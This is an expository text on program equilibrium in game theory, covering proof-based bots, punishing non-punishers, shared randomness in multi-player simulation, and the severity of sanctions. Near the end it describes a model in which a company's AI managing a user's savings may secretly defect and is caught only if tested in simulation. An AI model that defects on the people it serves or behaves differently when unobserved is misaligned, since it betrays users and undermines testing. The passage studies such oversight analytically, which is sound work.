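PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot can be called a punishment because CooperateBot has an owner who could have submitted a different program, unlike a virus or a rock. Against PrudentBot, an owner gets −1 with CooperateBot and 2 with FairBot, so leaving out the retaliation clause lowers the owner's score by three points. The omission also affects other players, because DefectBot gets points only from programs that cooperate with it, as CooperateBot does. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population and so make it harder for DefectBot to survive.

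Defecting against CooperateBot is both profitable and a penalty, so that case doesn't show whether PrudentBot would punish a program when there is nothing to gain. A hypothetical AppeaserBot, which cooperates with DefectBot but treats every other program exactly as FairBot does, separates the two. PrudentBot can't exploit AppeaserBot, which would defect in return, so an owner interested only in gain would want the two programs to cooperate for 2 points each. But PrudentBot checks that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, and AppeaserBot fails this check, so both programs defect and both owners get 0. PrudentBot's owner has given up 2 points to penalise AppeaserBot for leniency towards a program that isn't in the game.

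PrudentBot is designed to gain the extra point from exploiting other programs, and it treats leniency towards DefectBot as a sign that a program is safe to exploit. It therefore punishes that leniency even when it gains nothing by doing so.

PrudentBot also punishes some programs that aren't lenient. A commenter on the online post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if there is a proof that a proof of the other program's cooperation exists. No program can exploit this variant, and it defects against DefectBot. But PA+1 could prove that it defects against DefectBot only by proving PA+1's own consistency, which it can't do, so PrudentBot defects against the variant and both owners get 0.

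A strict standard causes similar trouble with programs that randomise. The ε-grounded program, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move, defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot a threshold, the minimum probability with which the other program must defect against DefectBot. With ε at 0.05, a PrudentBot with a threshold of 95% or less cooperates with the ε-grounded program and gets 2. A PrudentBot that requires certainty defects and gets 0.15 on average.

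Defecting against CooperateBot can also be a mistake if its owner submitted it as part of a plan. Oesterheld describes to Filan a plan in which a player chooses at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the next cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. An opponent that defects against the whole series gets 3 if it meets CooperateBot and 0 otherwise. If the player submits CooperateBot with probability c, the opponent averages 3c by defecting. Cooperating would get it 2, so defecting is better only if c is above 2/3. The same limit applies to ε in the ε-grounded program, which randomises during play.

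### Judging only by the treatment of others

Barasz and colleagues also describe JustBot, which ignores how the other program would treat JustBot and looks only at how it would treat FairBot:

```
if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with FairBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

JustBot punishes any program that would defect against FairBot, even if that program would have cooperated with JustBot. It can also be exploited by a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code. That program defects while JustBot cooperates, and gets a payoff of 3 every time.

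However, only a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot this way. FairBot and JustBot search for the same proof, so they take the same action against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that programs that respond only to provable behaviour can't treat the two differently.

A program that judges others by how they treat third parties can just as easily reward bad conduct. TrollBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. *Modal combat*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, notes that TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but not with any program that defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two programs that rely on provable behaviour ever act differently against a third of the same kind, then some program of that kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. So whatever a program does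 to third parties, some possible opponent would punish it. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would come across a TrollBot or a JustBot that wasn't built to make a point.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

PrudentBot's treatment of AppeaserBot resembles the familiar practice in repeated games of punishing players who fail to punish others. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) describes a strategy as an initial path of play and punishments for leaving it. Leaving a punishment already under way is also an offence, so a player who spares an offender is punished too.

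Abreu shows that one punishment per player is enough, whatever that player did, so no endless series of punishments is needed. With n players, n + 1 paths describe the whole arrangement: the initial path and one punishment for each player. If a player resists their own punishment, it starts again.

In repeated games, penalties for failing to punish keep players willing to punish even when doing so lowers their own payoff. Binding programs don't need these penalties to make them carry out a punishment. In the entry game, the incumbent's program follows its instruction to fight even though no one threatens to penalize the incumbent for not fighting.

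Second-order triggers can still influence the earlier decision whether to write a retaliation clause. An owner who expects to meet only FairBots gets 2 points with or without the clause, and leaving it out saves the computation needed to search for proofs. But if some opponents are PrudentBots, a program without the clause gets three points less against each of them than it would with the clause.

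Leniency is also much easier to detect in source code than in behavior. In a repeated game, a player who would never punish anyone looks like every other player until somebody offends, and in equilibrium nobody does. PrudentBot can identify such a program before anyone has acted. Punishing non-punishers is therefore easier between binding programs than between people, although it is less necessary.

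Being able to see so easily how a program would treat others could be dangerous. *Punishing Non-Punishers*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys for fear of the others. A citizen who would secretly refuse to kill is safe until someone breaks the rules. If the citizens were programs that read each other's code, the others would discover this at the first meeting. The entry also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to tolerate other people's tolerance, which means holding people's own mistakes against them but not their refusal to condemn someone else.

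### When standards clash

Even well-meant second-order standards can be incompatible. Suppose someone thinks that programs should protect CooperateBot instead of exploiting it, and writes a GuardianBot:

```
if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with this_program
and a proof that other_program cooperates with CooperateBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

FairBot meets this standard as well as PrudentBot's, since it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It therefore reaches mutual cooperation with both programs. Each of the two also cooperates with copies of itself, and nobody can exploit either. But when they meet, GuardianBot defects because PrudentBot would exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot then finds no proof that GuardianBot will cooperate, so it defects too. The payoffs for the program in each row are:

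| | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardianBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| GuardianBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and two points fewer against each GuardianBot. Against a mixture of these four opponents, it does better than FairBot only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as GuardianBots. GuardianBot never does better than FairBot here, so its owner would need another reason to submit it, such as protecting CooperateBots they have elsewhere.

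Two programs can defect against each other even if their programmers agree about what deserves punishment. LaVictoire and a reader worked out an example in the discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper. One PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA) to look for a proof of cooperation and PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The other uses PA+1 and PA+2 for these steps, where PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Both defect against DefectBot and cooperate with FairBot. But proving that the second PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The first PrudentBot therefore defects against the second, which finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well.

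LaVictoire's remedy keeps Peano arithmetic for the proof of cooperation but uses a far stronger system, such as PA+100, for the DefectBot check. This PrudentBot cooperates with both of the others and with the FairBot variant that looks for a proof of a proof. A stronger system can't make PrudentBot and GuardianBot cooperate, though, because PrudentBot really would defect against CooperateBot.

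## Who punishes whom when there are three or more programs?

When three or more programs interact and one deviates, a program has to identify which of the others did it before it can punish the right one, a problem that doesn't arise with only two. It may also need help from other programs, because some punishments work only if several programs impose them together.

### A fine for the wrong player

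Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave them alone or fine one of them 3 points, which go to the other. This choice doesn't affect Player 1's own payoff.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 |
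|---|---|---|---|
| leaves them alone | cooperates | cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| leaves them alone | defects | cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| fines player 2 | defects | cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| fines player 2 | defects | defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| fines player 3 | defects | defects | 0, 11, 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting, so a fine of 3 from player 1 is too small to deter them. Player 3 can take away another 3 by defecting in return. Together, the two penalties leave player 2 with 5 points, one less than they would get by cooperating. But if player 1 fines player 3 for the retaliatory defection instead of fining player 2, player 2 gets 11, as much as if nobody had retaliated.

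### Finding the culprit by text

Tennenholtz's program for many players compares its own text with every other player's program in order, starting with player 1. At the first mismatch, it stops and plays its sanction against that player. If all the texts match, it plays its part of the agreement.

When one player deviates, all the others find the same mismatch in that player's program text and punish that player. They can't mistake each other's retaliation for an offence, because retaliating doesn't change a program's text.

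However, these programs, like CliqueBot, punish harmless differences. Suppose the owners in the game above all intend to submit the agreed program, but each uses different spacing. Player 1's program finds a mismatch with player 2's program and fines player 2. The other two programs find a mismatch with player 1's program and defect to punish player 1. The payoffs are 0, 5 and 11.

### Simulating one opponent at a time

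Programs that run each other instead of comparing texts don't have this problem. With two players, Oesterheld's ε-grounded program runs at most one opponent. With three, it would seem natural to run both. But each of those would run two more programs, and so on, and the original program can't finish until all of them have. If h is the probability that it finishes, then

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because the program either cooperates at once, with probability ε, or waits for two simulations that each finish with probability h. The probability is the smaller solution of this equation, ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.05, the program finishes only one time in nineteen.

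Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion and is enough in some games. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2. A player who defects gains a point but loses one for each other player who defects in response. If every program copies the opponent it simulates, no player gains on average by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because a defection hurts all the other players equally.

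In the game with fines, player 1 does need to know who defected unprovoked. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program and finds that it defects. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or its program may have run player 3's, found a defection and retaliated. In the second case player 1 should fine player 3, but a single simulated action doesn't show which case it is.

Suppose ε is close to 0 and player 1 tosses a coin to decide whose program to run, then fines that player if the program defects. If player 2 always defects, player 3 nearly always retaliates, so player 1 fines each of them about half the time and the fines cancel out. Player 2 gains 5 points from defecting and loses 3 from player 3's retaliation, so player 2 still gains overall by defecting. Changing the odds of checking each player can't deter both of them. Deterring player 2 would require the probability of checking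 player 2 to exceed the probability of checking player 3 by at least two-thirds, and deterring player 3 would require the reverse. Fining whichever player wasn't checked fails for similar reasons.

### Reconstructing who defected first

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program simulate a whole history. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, which gives them a common position in an imagined repeated game:

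```
T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
for each position from 1 to T:
    run every program, including this one, at that position
at position T + 1, play what the agreed rule prescribes after this history
```

A program simulates another at an earlier position by removing numbers from the front of the sequence. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so all three programs are at position 3. Each program simulates all three on the sequence starting with 0.04, which puts the simulated programs at position 1, where they act without simulating any program. It then simulates all three on the sequence starting with 0.35, which puts them at position 2, where they respond to what happened at position 1. The simulations always end because each runs at an earlier position than the program that started it.

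A program can't determine from its sequence whether it is in a simulation, just as a player in a repeated game can't tell whether there will be another round.

In the game with fines, the rule is that player 1 fines whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. If player 2 defects at position 1, player 3 retaliates at position 2. At position 3, player 1's program has found both defections and uses their order to identify player 2 as the one to fine.

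With three programs and ten earlier positions, a program that doesn't store its results sets off 4¹⁰ − 1 simulations, more than a million, because the simulated programs run simulations too. Only 30 of them are different, so a program that stores its results can finish quickly. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

With shared randomness, a folk theorem holds for any number of players. If an agreement gives every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, the programs can sustain it in equilibrium with a small enough ε. This includes agreements that require a joint lottery. In the fight-or-relinquish game, for example, player 1 could fight at odd positions and player 2 at even ones. Since both are always at the same position, exactly one of them fights, and each gets the prize about half the time. In the proof, everyone responds to the first deviation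 by holding the deviator to their minimax payoff from then on.

### Using the same random numbers

The programs can also draw random numbers privately, but the theorem relies on treating this as an offence, at least until someone else has deviated. A program that acts on private numbers may behave differently in the real game from how it behaves in a simulation. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources at random, where the others can prevent the theft only if they know which one. No procedure can decide in general whether private numbers affect what a program does, so Cooper and colleagues' programs check whether another program reads them at all. Filan doubts that players would think to agree on such a rule, since a player might feel entitled to private randomness. Oesterheld concedes this and says one might want to allow it for choosing a password, for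 example.

The programs need a source for the shared numbers. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, assume a device that simulates all the players together, and show that using it is equivalent to playing a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues suggest generating the sequence without a central device, from random strings that the players write into their programs, much as in Fortnow's model.

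Strings of limited length can generate only a limited number of sequences, so there must be a highest possible position. A program at that position could safely defect, because it would know it wasn't in a simulation. The same problem arises in the last round of a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, exploiting this would take more effort than it is worth in practice, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

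The players must also agree on ε. If their values differ, the programs still finish, but they no longer correspond exactly to players in a repeated game.

### Three pirates with separate random numbers

Without a shared sequence, each program must draw its own random numbers and run the other programs on them. Cooper and colleagues show the consequences in a game in which three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to take more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer.

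- If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces.
- If one or two defect, each defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If all three defect, pirates 1 and 2 get 14 each.
- If at least two hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.
- A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs the pirate who hired them 1 piece if nobody defects.

With shared numbers, the pirates can sustain cooperation by hiring lawyers at every position after the first deviation. A deviator gains 4 pieces if the first deviation falls in the real game and loses 1 if it falls in an earlier, simulated round. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so deviating brings no expected gain if ε is at most 1/5.

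Now suppose the numbers are separate. Pirate 1 submits a program that looks at the number just after the first one below ε. It defects if that number is below 3/4 and otherwise cooperates. Cutting numbers off the front of a sequence doesn't change which number this is, so when pirate 2's program runs pirate 1's at several positions, it finds a defection at all of them or at none. However many positions it checks, it detects the deviation with probability at most 3/4.

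The same is true of pirate 3's program. But because the two programs use different numbers, one may find a defection when the other doesn't, and neither result shows what pirate 1 is doing in the real game. As Oesterheld tells Filan, one player's simulation may show two players punishing the third together while the other player's simulation shows everyone cooperating, so the first player punishes alone.

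Suppose pirates 2 and 3 hire a lawyer whenever they detect a defection, and let each detect one with the full probability of 3/4. They both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise there is at most one lawyer, so pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, which averages 13. Pirate 1's expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If pirates 2 and 3 punish by defecting instead, they can't hurt pirate 1 when pirate 1 defects. Those cases alone contribute 3/4 × 14 = 10.5 pieces to pirate 1's average. Pirate 1 also gets 10 when all three happen to cooperate, which has probability 1/64 and brings the average to about 10.66. Mixing the two sanctions is no more effective, so pirate 1 always does better than the 10 pieces from cooperating. With a shared sequence and ε close to 0, the lawyers would appear almost exactly when pirate 1 defected, and the same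 program would average only about 9.25.

### Would more simulations help?

Running a program several times on independent random numbers can make deviations easier to detect. Cooper and colleagues show this with a two-player example. Player 1 has \$3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to \$6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return \$4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the \$4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice and sends the \$3 only if it returns the \$4 both times.

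If player 2 switched to a program that kept everything with probability q, it would earn 2 + 4q on average whenever player 1 sent the money, but it would pass both tests only with probability (1 − q)². Its expected payoff is the product of these, which is never more than the \$2 it would get from honesty. With a single test, player 2 could gain by keeping the money occasionally. At q = 1/4, its expected payoff would be 3/4 × 3 = \$2.25.

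This works because player 2 does not need to simulate player 1. Each pirate, by contrast, has to be deterred by the other two, and Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulating one another cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness. They define a program's position as the number of layers of simulation it sets off. Another program can detect a deviation that begins at one position only if its own position is later.

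1. Let t be the last position that pirate 1's program reaches or passes with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that it defects from there on.
2. Defecting in return can't deter this, because pirate 1 already averages at least 10.5. The other two must hire lawyers.
3. Pirate 1 gains 4 from an undetected defection, while the lawyers cost only 1. Even if pirate 3 always detected the defection, pirate 2 would have to do so with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach position t + 1 with at least that probability.
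4. Pirate 2 can then defect from position t + 1 on. By the same reasoning, deterring this requires pirate 1's program to reach position t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the last position it reaches that often.

Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain without shared randomness remains an open question.

### When separate punishments are enough

Shared randomness isn't necessary in the game with fines. Each program can draw its own random numbers and simulate its own history. The histories may differ, but in each one the offence comes before the retaliation, so every program can identify the first defector. The programs can't coordinate when to punish, but they don't need to, because player 2 loses 3 points from a fine and 3 from player 3's defection whether or not the two coincide.

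If player 2 defects with probability q, the gain is 5q. Each of the other two programs detects the deviation with probability at least q(1 − ε), so player 2 expects to lose at least 6q(1 − ε). Defecting doesn't pay if

5q ≤ 6q(1 − ε), or equivalently ε ≤ 1/6.

With ε at 0.1, for example, player 2 gains 5q and loses at least 5.4q.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games in which, as in this one, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The theorem covers agreements that players can carry out with independent lotteries. Payoffs in the pirate game don't add up this way, because the effect of hiring one lawyer depends on whether someone else hires another.

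### Sanctions that need a shared secret

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates. If one pirate submits a different text, the other two detect the mismatch and hire lawyers, and the deviator gets 9. But the programs can't coordinate a sanction that has to be random. For example, suppose a thief chooses one of two doors, and two guards can stop the thief only if both are at that door. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they stop the thief a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent lotteries does better against a thief who knows the odds. If they toss one coin and both go to the door it selects, they stop the thief half the time.

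Kalai and colleagues say that their commitment devices can coordinate such a sanction. The guards could choose a door using the same kind of jointly controlled lottery that shares out the prize in fight-or-relinquish, as long as the thief's device can't base its choice on the numbers the guards pick.

To hold a deviator below the payoff that punishers can force with independent lotteries, they would need random numbers that they share with each other but hide from the deviator. The shared sequence in Cooper and colleagues' model wouldn't work, because the deviator's program receives it too. Their folk theorem therefore defines the minimax payoff by what punishers can achieve with independent lotteries.

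## Are the harshest possible threats free?

When every program matches the agreed text, no sanction is carried out, so its severity seems to make no difference. In the entry game, the incumbent gets 4 as long as the entrant stays out, even if the incumbent's program threatens a price war in which the incumbent would lose a million points. The expected loss from a threat is the probability that something triggers it, multiplied by what its owner would then lose. In equilibrium that probability is zero, so the expected loss is also zero. By this argument, an owner may as well choose the harshest sanction available, as Tennenholtz does in proving the folk theorem.

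### One punishment for every offence

The theory of repeated games contains a similar argument. Abreu showed that when players discount the future, each player has a worst subgame perfect equilibrium. If a player can be deterred from deviating at all, the threat of switching to that equilibrium is enough. So each player needs only one punishment, and there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Nobody deviates in equilibrium, so the punishment is never carried out, and making it milder for small offences would have no benefit.

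Abreu's punishments work only if the punishers are willing to carry them out, though. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that this requirement can make a single harsh punishment unworkable when players can react within the same round. In the paper's example, an entrant can stay out or enter with product A or B, and the incumbent can fight only product A.

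| | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 11 |
| Enters with A, incumbent accommodates | 6 | 6 |
| Enters with A, incumbent fights | 1 | 5 |
| Enters with B | 3 | 3 |

The firms then play a second round, which has three equilibria worth 6, 4 or 2 to each of them. If they play the equilibrium worth 6 when the entrant stays out, the entrant gets 6 in total. Suppose they play the one worth 2 after any entry. The incumbent then accommodates product A, because 6 + 2 is more than 5 + 2, and the entrant gets 8. To make the incumbent fight product A, the firms have to reward it for fighting by playing the equilibrium worth 4. The incumbent then gets 9 by fighting instead of 8 by accommodating, and the entrant gets only 5. But they can't also play that equilibrium after product B, because the entrant would get 3 + 4 = 7 by choosing B, so the punishment has to depend on the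 product.

A binding program makes the reward unnecessary. If the incumbent's program is sure to fight product A, the worst equilibrium can follow every entry. The entrant gets 3 by entering with A and 5 by entering with B, so it stays out. Mailath and colleagues find that a single punishment also works if the firms choose their plans for the round simultaneously, because no subgame then begins at the decision to fight. Program games have the same structure, and the case for one harsh punishment looks even stronger in them than in Abreu's setting.

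### When the other side might not be deterred

The argument breaks down if the incumbent isn't certain that the threat will work. With the original payoffs, the threat is worth submitting only if q, the probability that the entrant's program enters regardless, is at most 0.4. Beyond that, the incumbent does better to accommodate and get 2. If a price war would leave the incumbent with −10 instead of −1, the threat is worth

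4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q,

and the limit falls to 1/7. In general, if fighting leaves the incumbent with −L, the limit is 2/(4 + L). For a loss of 100 it is about 2%, and for a loss of a million it is about two in a million.

The additional loss to the incumbent buys no additional deterrence here, because the entrant would already lose a point in the original price war. In fact, the incumbent could threaten less. Suppose its program fights an entry with probability f and otherwise accommodates. By entering, the entrant gets

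2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f,

which is no better than staying out once f reaches 2/3. With f at 2/3, an undeterred entry leaves the incumbent with 0 on average instead of −1, and the threat is worth submitting for any q up to 1/2. If fighting leaves the incumbent with −10, the same change raises the limit from 1/7 to 1/5. In practice the incumbent would want f slightly above 2/3, since at exactly 2/3 the entrant is indifferent.

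### The smallest sanction that works

The same calculation gives a minimal sanction for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Take a milder CliqueBot:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    with probability s: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

The best deviation is to always defect, which brings 3 when this program cooperates and 0 when it defects. The deviator averages 3(1 − s), which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if

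s ≥ 1/3.

Cooper and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning in one of their proofs. If guaranteed punishment leaves a deviator worse off than deterrence requires, then some probability of punishment below one is also enough to deter, because the deviator's payoff changes continuously with that probability.

One third is also the lowest discount factor at which the grim trigger deters cheating. A player who cheats against the grim trigger gets 3 in one round and 0 in all later rounds. If the weights of all the rounds add up to 1, the first round has weight 1 − δ and the later rounds together have weight δ, so the cheater averages 3(1 − δ). In the program game, s takes the place of δ, because a cheater gets 3 with probability 1 − s and 0 with probability s. In both games, punishment deters cheating only if its weight or probability is at least one third.

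A mild sanction does less damage when two owners fail to coordinate. If their CliqueBots differ by one space, both programs defect and both owners get 0. If both programs instead defect with probability s = 1/3, each owner averages 4/3.

Once the texts differ, however, each owner would prefer their own program to defect for certain, since defecting earns an extra point whatever the other program does. Both owners gain from mildness only if both programs are mild. The agreed text can keep both mild, because an owner who raises s changes the text and so triggers the other program's sanction.

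### Becker's case for maximal fines

Economists had a similar debate about criminal law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, points out that catching offenders is expensive, while a fine merely transfers money. If offenders are neutral towards risk, they care only about the expected fine. In an example from Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a certain fine of $100. The state can therefore halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and save money on policing. Repeating this leads to a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker adds that the argument fails if offenders like risk, and he thinks the evidence on serious crimes suggests that they do.

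A program can similarly save effort by reading its opponent only some of the time. Suppose it reads the other program with probability r, defects with probability s if it finds a mismatch, and otherwise cooperates. A constant defector then meets defection with probability rs, so rs must be at least 1/3 to deter it. If the program always defects on finding a mismatch (s = 1), it needs to read only a third of its opponents. The ε-grounded program works like this when ε is at its maximum of 2/3, since it then runs the other program only a third of the time.

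Unlike a fine, the sanction in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a limit. A program can do nothing harsher than defect for certain, so it has to read at least a third of its opponents. Other games allow harsher sanctions and therefore less frequent checks, but no sanction deters a deviation that the other program can't detect. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the contract theory principle that an additional signal can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the agent did.

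### Wrongful punishment

Stigler objects that harsh enforcement also catches innocent people, and that convicting them weakens deterrence. Someone who risks punishment either way has less to lose by offending. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit Ivan Png with the point that acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both reduce deterrence. Deterrence depends on the difference between the expected fines for offenders and for everyone else.

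The rule carries over directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program's trigger misses a defector with probability m and wrongly goes off against a cooperator with probability w. Against this program, a cooperator averages 2 − 3ws and a defector averages 3 − 3(1 − m)s. Cooperating is at least as good if

s(1 − m − w) ≥ 1/3.

The two kinds of error count equally. If each has a probability of 10%, the smallest sufficient s rises from 1/3 to 5/12. A harsher sanction can therefore make up for errors, but it also increases a cooperator's average loss from wrongful punishment, which is 0.125 points when s is 5/12 and 0.3 points when s is 1. If the two error rates add up to more than 2/3, even certain defection (s = 1) doesn't deter.

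Polinsky and Shavell also note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Becker suggests that courts provide a partial safeguard, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is extreme. This safeguard is missing when a binding program carries out the punishment.

### Leaving a reason to do less harm

Stigler's other objection is that the harshest penalties can undermine marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a smaller offence over a larger one. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Abreu can ignore this problem because nobody offends in equilibrium in his model. Stigler assumes that some people will offend whatever the penalty, so the penalties affect how much harm they do.

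In a program game, a programmer might want to cooperate but be unable to submit the agreed text, perhaps because it is in a language their machine doesn't run. CliqueBot defects against anything else they submit, so they get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The harsh sanction therefore leads them to defect even though they wanted to cooperate.

A graded clause avoids this. Suppose the program defects with probability s₁ against a different text that provably cooperates, and with probability s₂ against any other mismatch. The programmer gets 2 − 3s₁ by cooperating provably and 3 − 3s₂ by defecting, so cooperation pays if

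s₂ − s₁ ≥ 1/3.

With s₁ at 1/3 and s₂ at 1, the programmer gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Submitting the agreed text would still have brought 2, so anyone able to submit it has a reason to. If both penalties are at their maximum, the programmer gets the same by cooperating as by defecting. Polinsky and Shavell warn that setting lower penalties for minor offences than for serious ones can conflict with deterring offences in general, because the lower penalties may have to be so low that they no longer deter anyone.

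### Weak dominance and trembling hands

Game theorists have a standard argument against threats that would hurt the player who carried them out. If the firms in the entry game choose actions directly, accommodating weakly dominates fighting, meaning that it is never worse for the incumbent and sometimes better. Selten's 1975 test, now known as trembling-hand perfection, builds on this idea. It assigns every possible action some small chance of happening by mistake. An equilibrium passes if its strategies remain best replies as these mistakes become rarer. A plan to fight fails because any chance of an accidental entry makes accommodating better.

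This argument no longer works when programs can read each other. For any Prisoner's Dilemma program P, there is a possible opponent that cooperates with the exact text of P and defects against everything else. P earns at least 2 against this opponent, and every other program earns at most 0. So no program in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weakly dominated, not even one that always cooperates. The instruction to fight in the entry game isn't weakly dominated either, because an entrant's program might stay out only when it reads exactly that instruction.

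The instruction to fight also remains the incumbent's best reply to such an entrant when the entrant trembles, as long as it comes in by mistake no more than 40% of the time.

Trembles do matter when the incumbent chooses between several sanctions that would all be enough. Suppose the entrant's program reads f, the probability of a fight, and stays out if f is at least 2/3. Without mistakes, every f from 2/3 to 1 earns the incumbent 4. If the entrant comes in by mistake with probability q, the incumbent averages

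4(1 − q) + q(2 − 3f),

which falls as f rises. With q at 1/10, the incumbent gets 3.6 if f is 2/3 and 3.5 if f is 1. However rare the mistakes, the mildest sufficient threat does best.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trembling-hand reasoning favours the harshest sanction, because when the other player submits a wrong program by mistake, the punisher gains a point by defecting instead of cooperating. This reasoning discourages only sanctions that would hurt the player imposing them, so it doesn't protect a player whose program fails a test by accident.

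### Paying for the check

Even if nobody makes a mistake, a program has to examine its opponent every time to know whether to punish. In Fortnow's model, each step of computation multiplies payoffs by about 1 − 10⁻¹² with current technology. Fortnow's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma are each one point higher than the ones used here, so mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. A check of a billion steps reduces the 3 to about 2.997. Cooperating after the check remains better than defecting at once, which earns about 1, until the check takes about 1.1 trillion steps.

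A player can't save this time by leaving out the check, because the agreed text includes it and the other program would detect the change. But the threat works only if the agreement gives the player something to lose. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 has an action that always gives a payoff of 1, which is also the most player 1 can get in the game. No sanction can push player 1 below 1, so player 1 takes that action immediately and skips the check. Player 2 can then switch to an action with a higher payoff without being punished, so the agreement fails. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement that leaves one player with exactly the minimax payoff fails in the same way, because that player would rather defect at once than spend time on a check, however harsh the threat.

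A player who isn't bound to check the other player will do so only some of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let an AI made by a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and she loses her savings. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out what it will do, then walk away if it would defect.

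If Alice always paid for the test, Bobble would always submit a cooperative AI, and she could stop paying. If she never paid, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice tests the AI with probability 5/6 and Bobble submits a defecting one with probability 7/100. Defecting succeeds one time in six, so it earns Bobble $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. If Alice skips the test, she has a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an average loss of $7,000, which equals the price of the test.

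Suppose that in this example Bobble also pays a penalty of $100,000, which doesn't go to Alice, whenever the test catches a defecting AI. Bobble is now indifferent when Alice tests only half the time, because 150,000/2 − 100,000/2 is again $25,000. But Alice's calculation hasn't changed, so Bobble must still defect 7% of the time to make the test worth its price. The penalty reduces testing, as Becker's argument predicts, but not defection. If Alice had to impose the penalty at a cost to her of $30,000, she would have less reason to test, and Bobble's rate of defection would rise to 10%.

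A cheaper test deters defection better. Kovařík and colleagues show that over a wide range of prices, Alice's testing rate stays at 5/6, while Bobble's defection rate is proportional to the price. At $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make their AI easier to understand or pay part of the cost of testing it.

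### What else a severe threat can enforce

A harsher threat can enforce worse agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the sanction is to defect with probability s, a deviator can get 3 − 3s by always defecting. The agreement must give each player at least that much. The most lopsided agreements that different sanctions can enforce are as follows:

| Probability of defecting when triggered | Worse-off player gets | Better-off player gets |
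|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2⅓ |
| 1 | 0 | 2⅔ |

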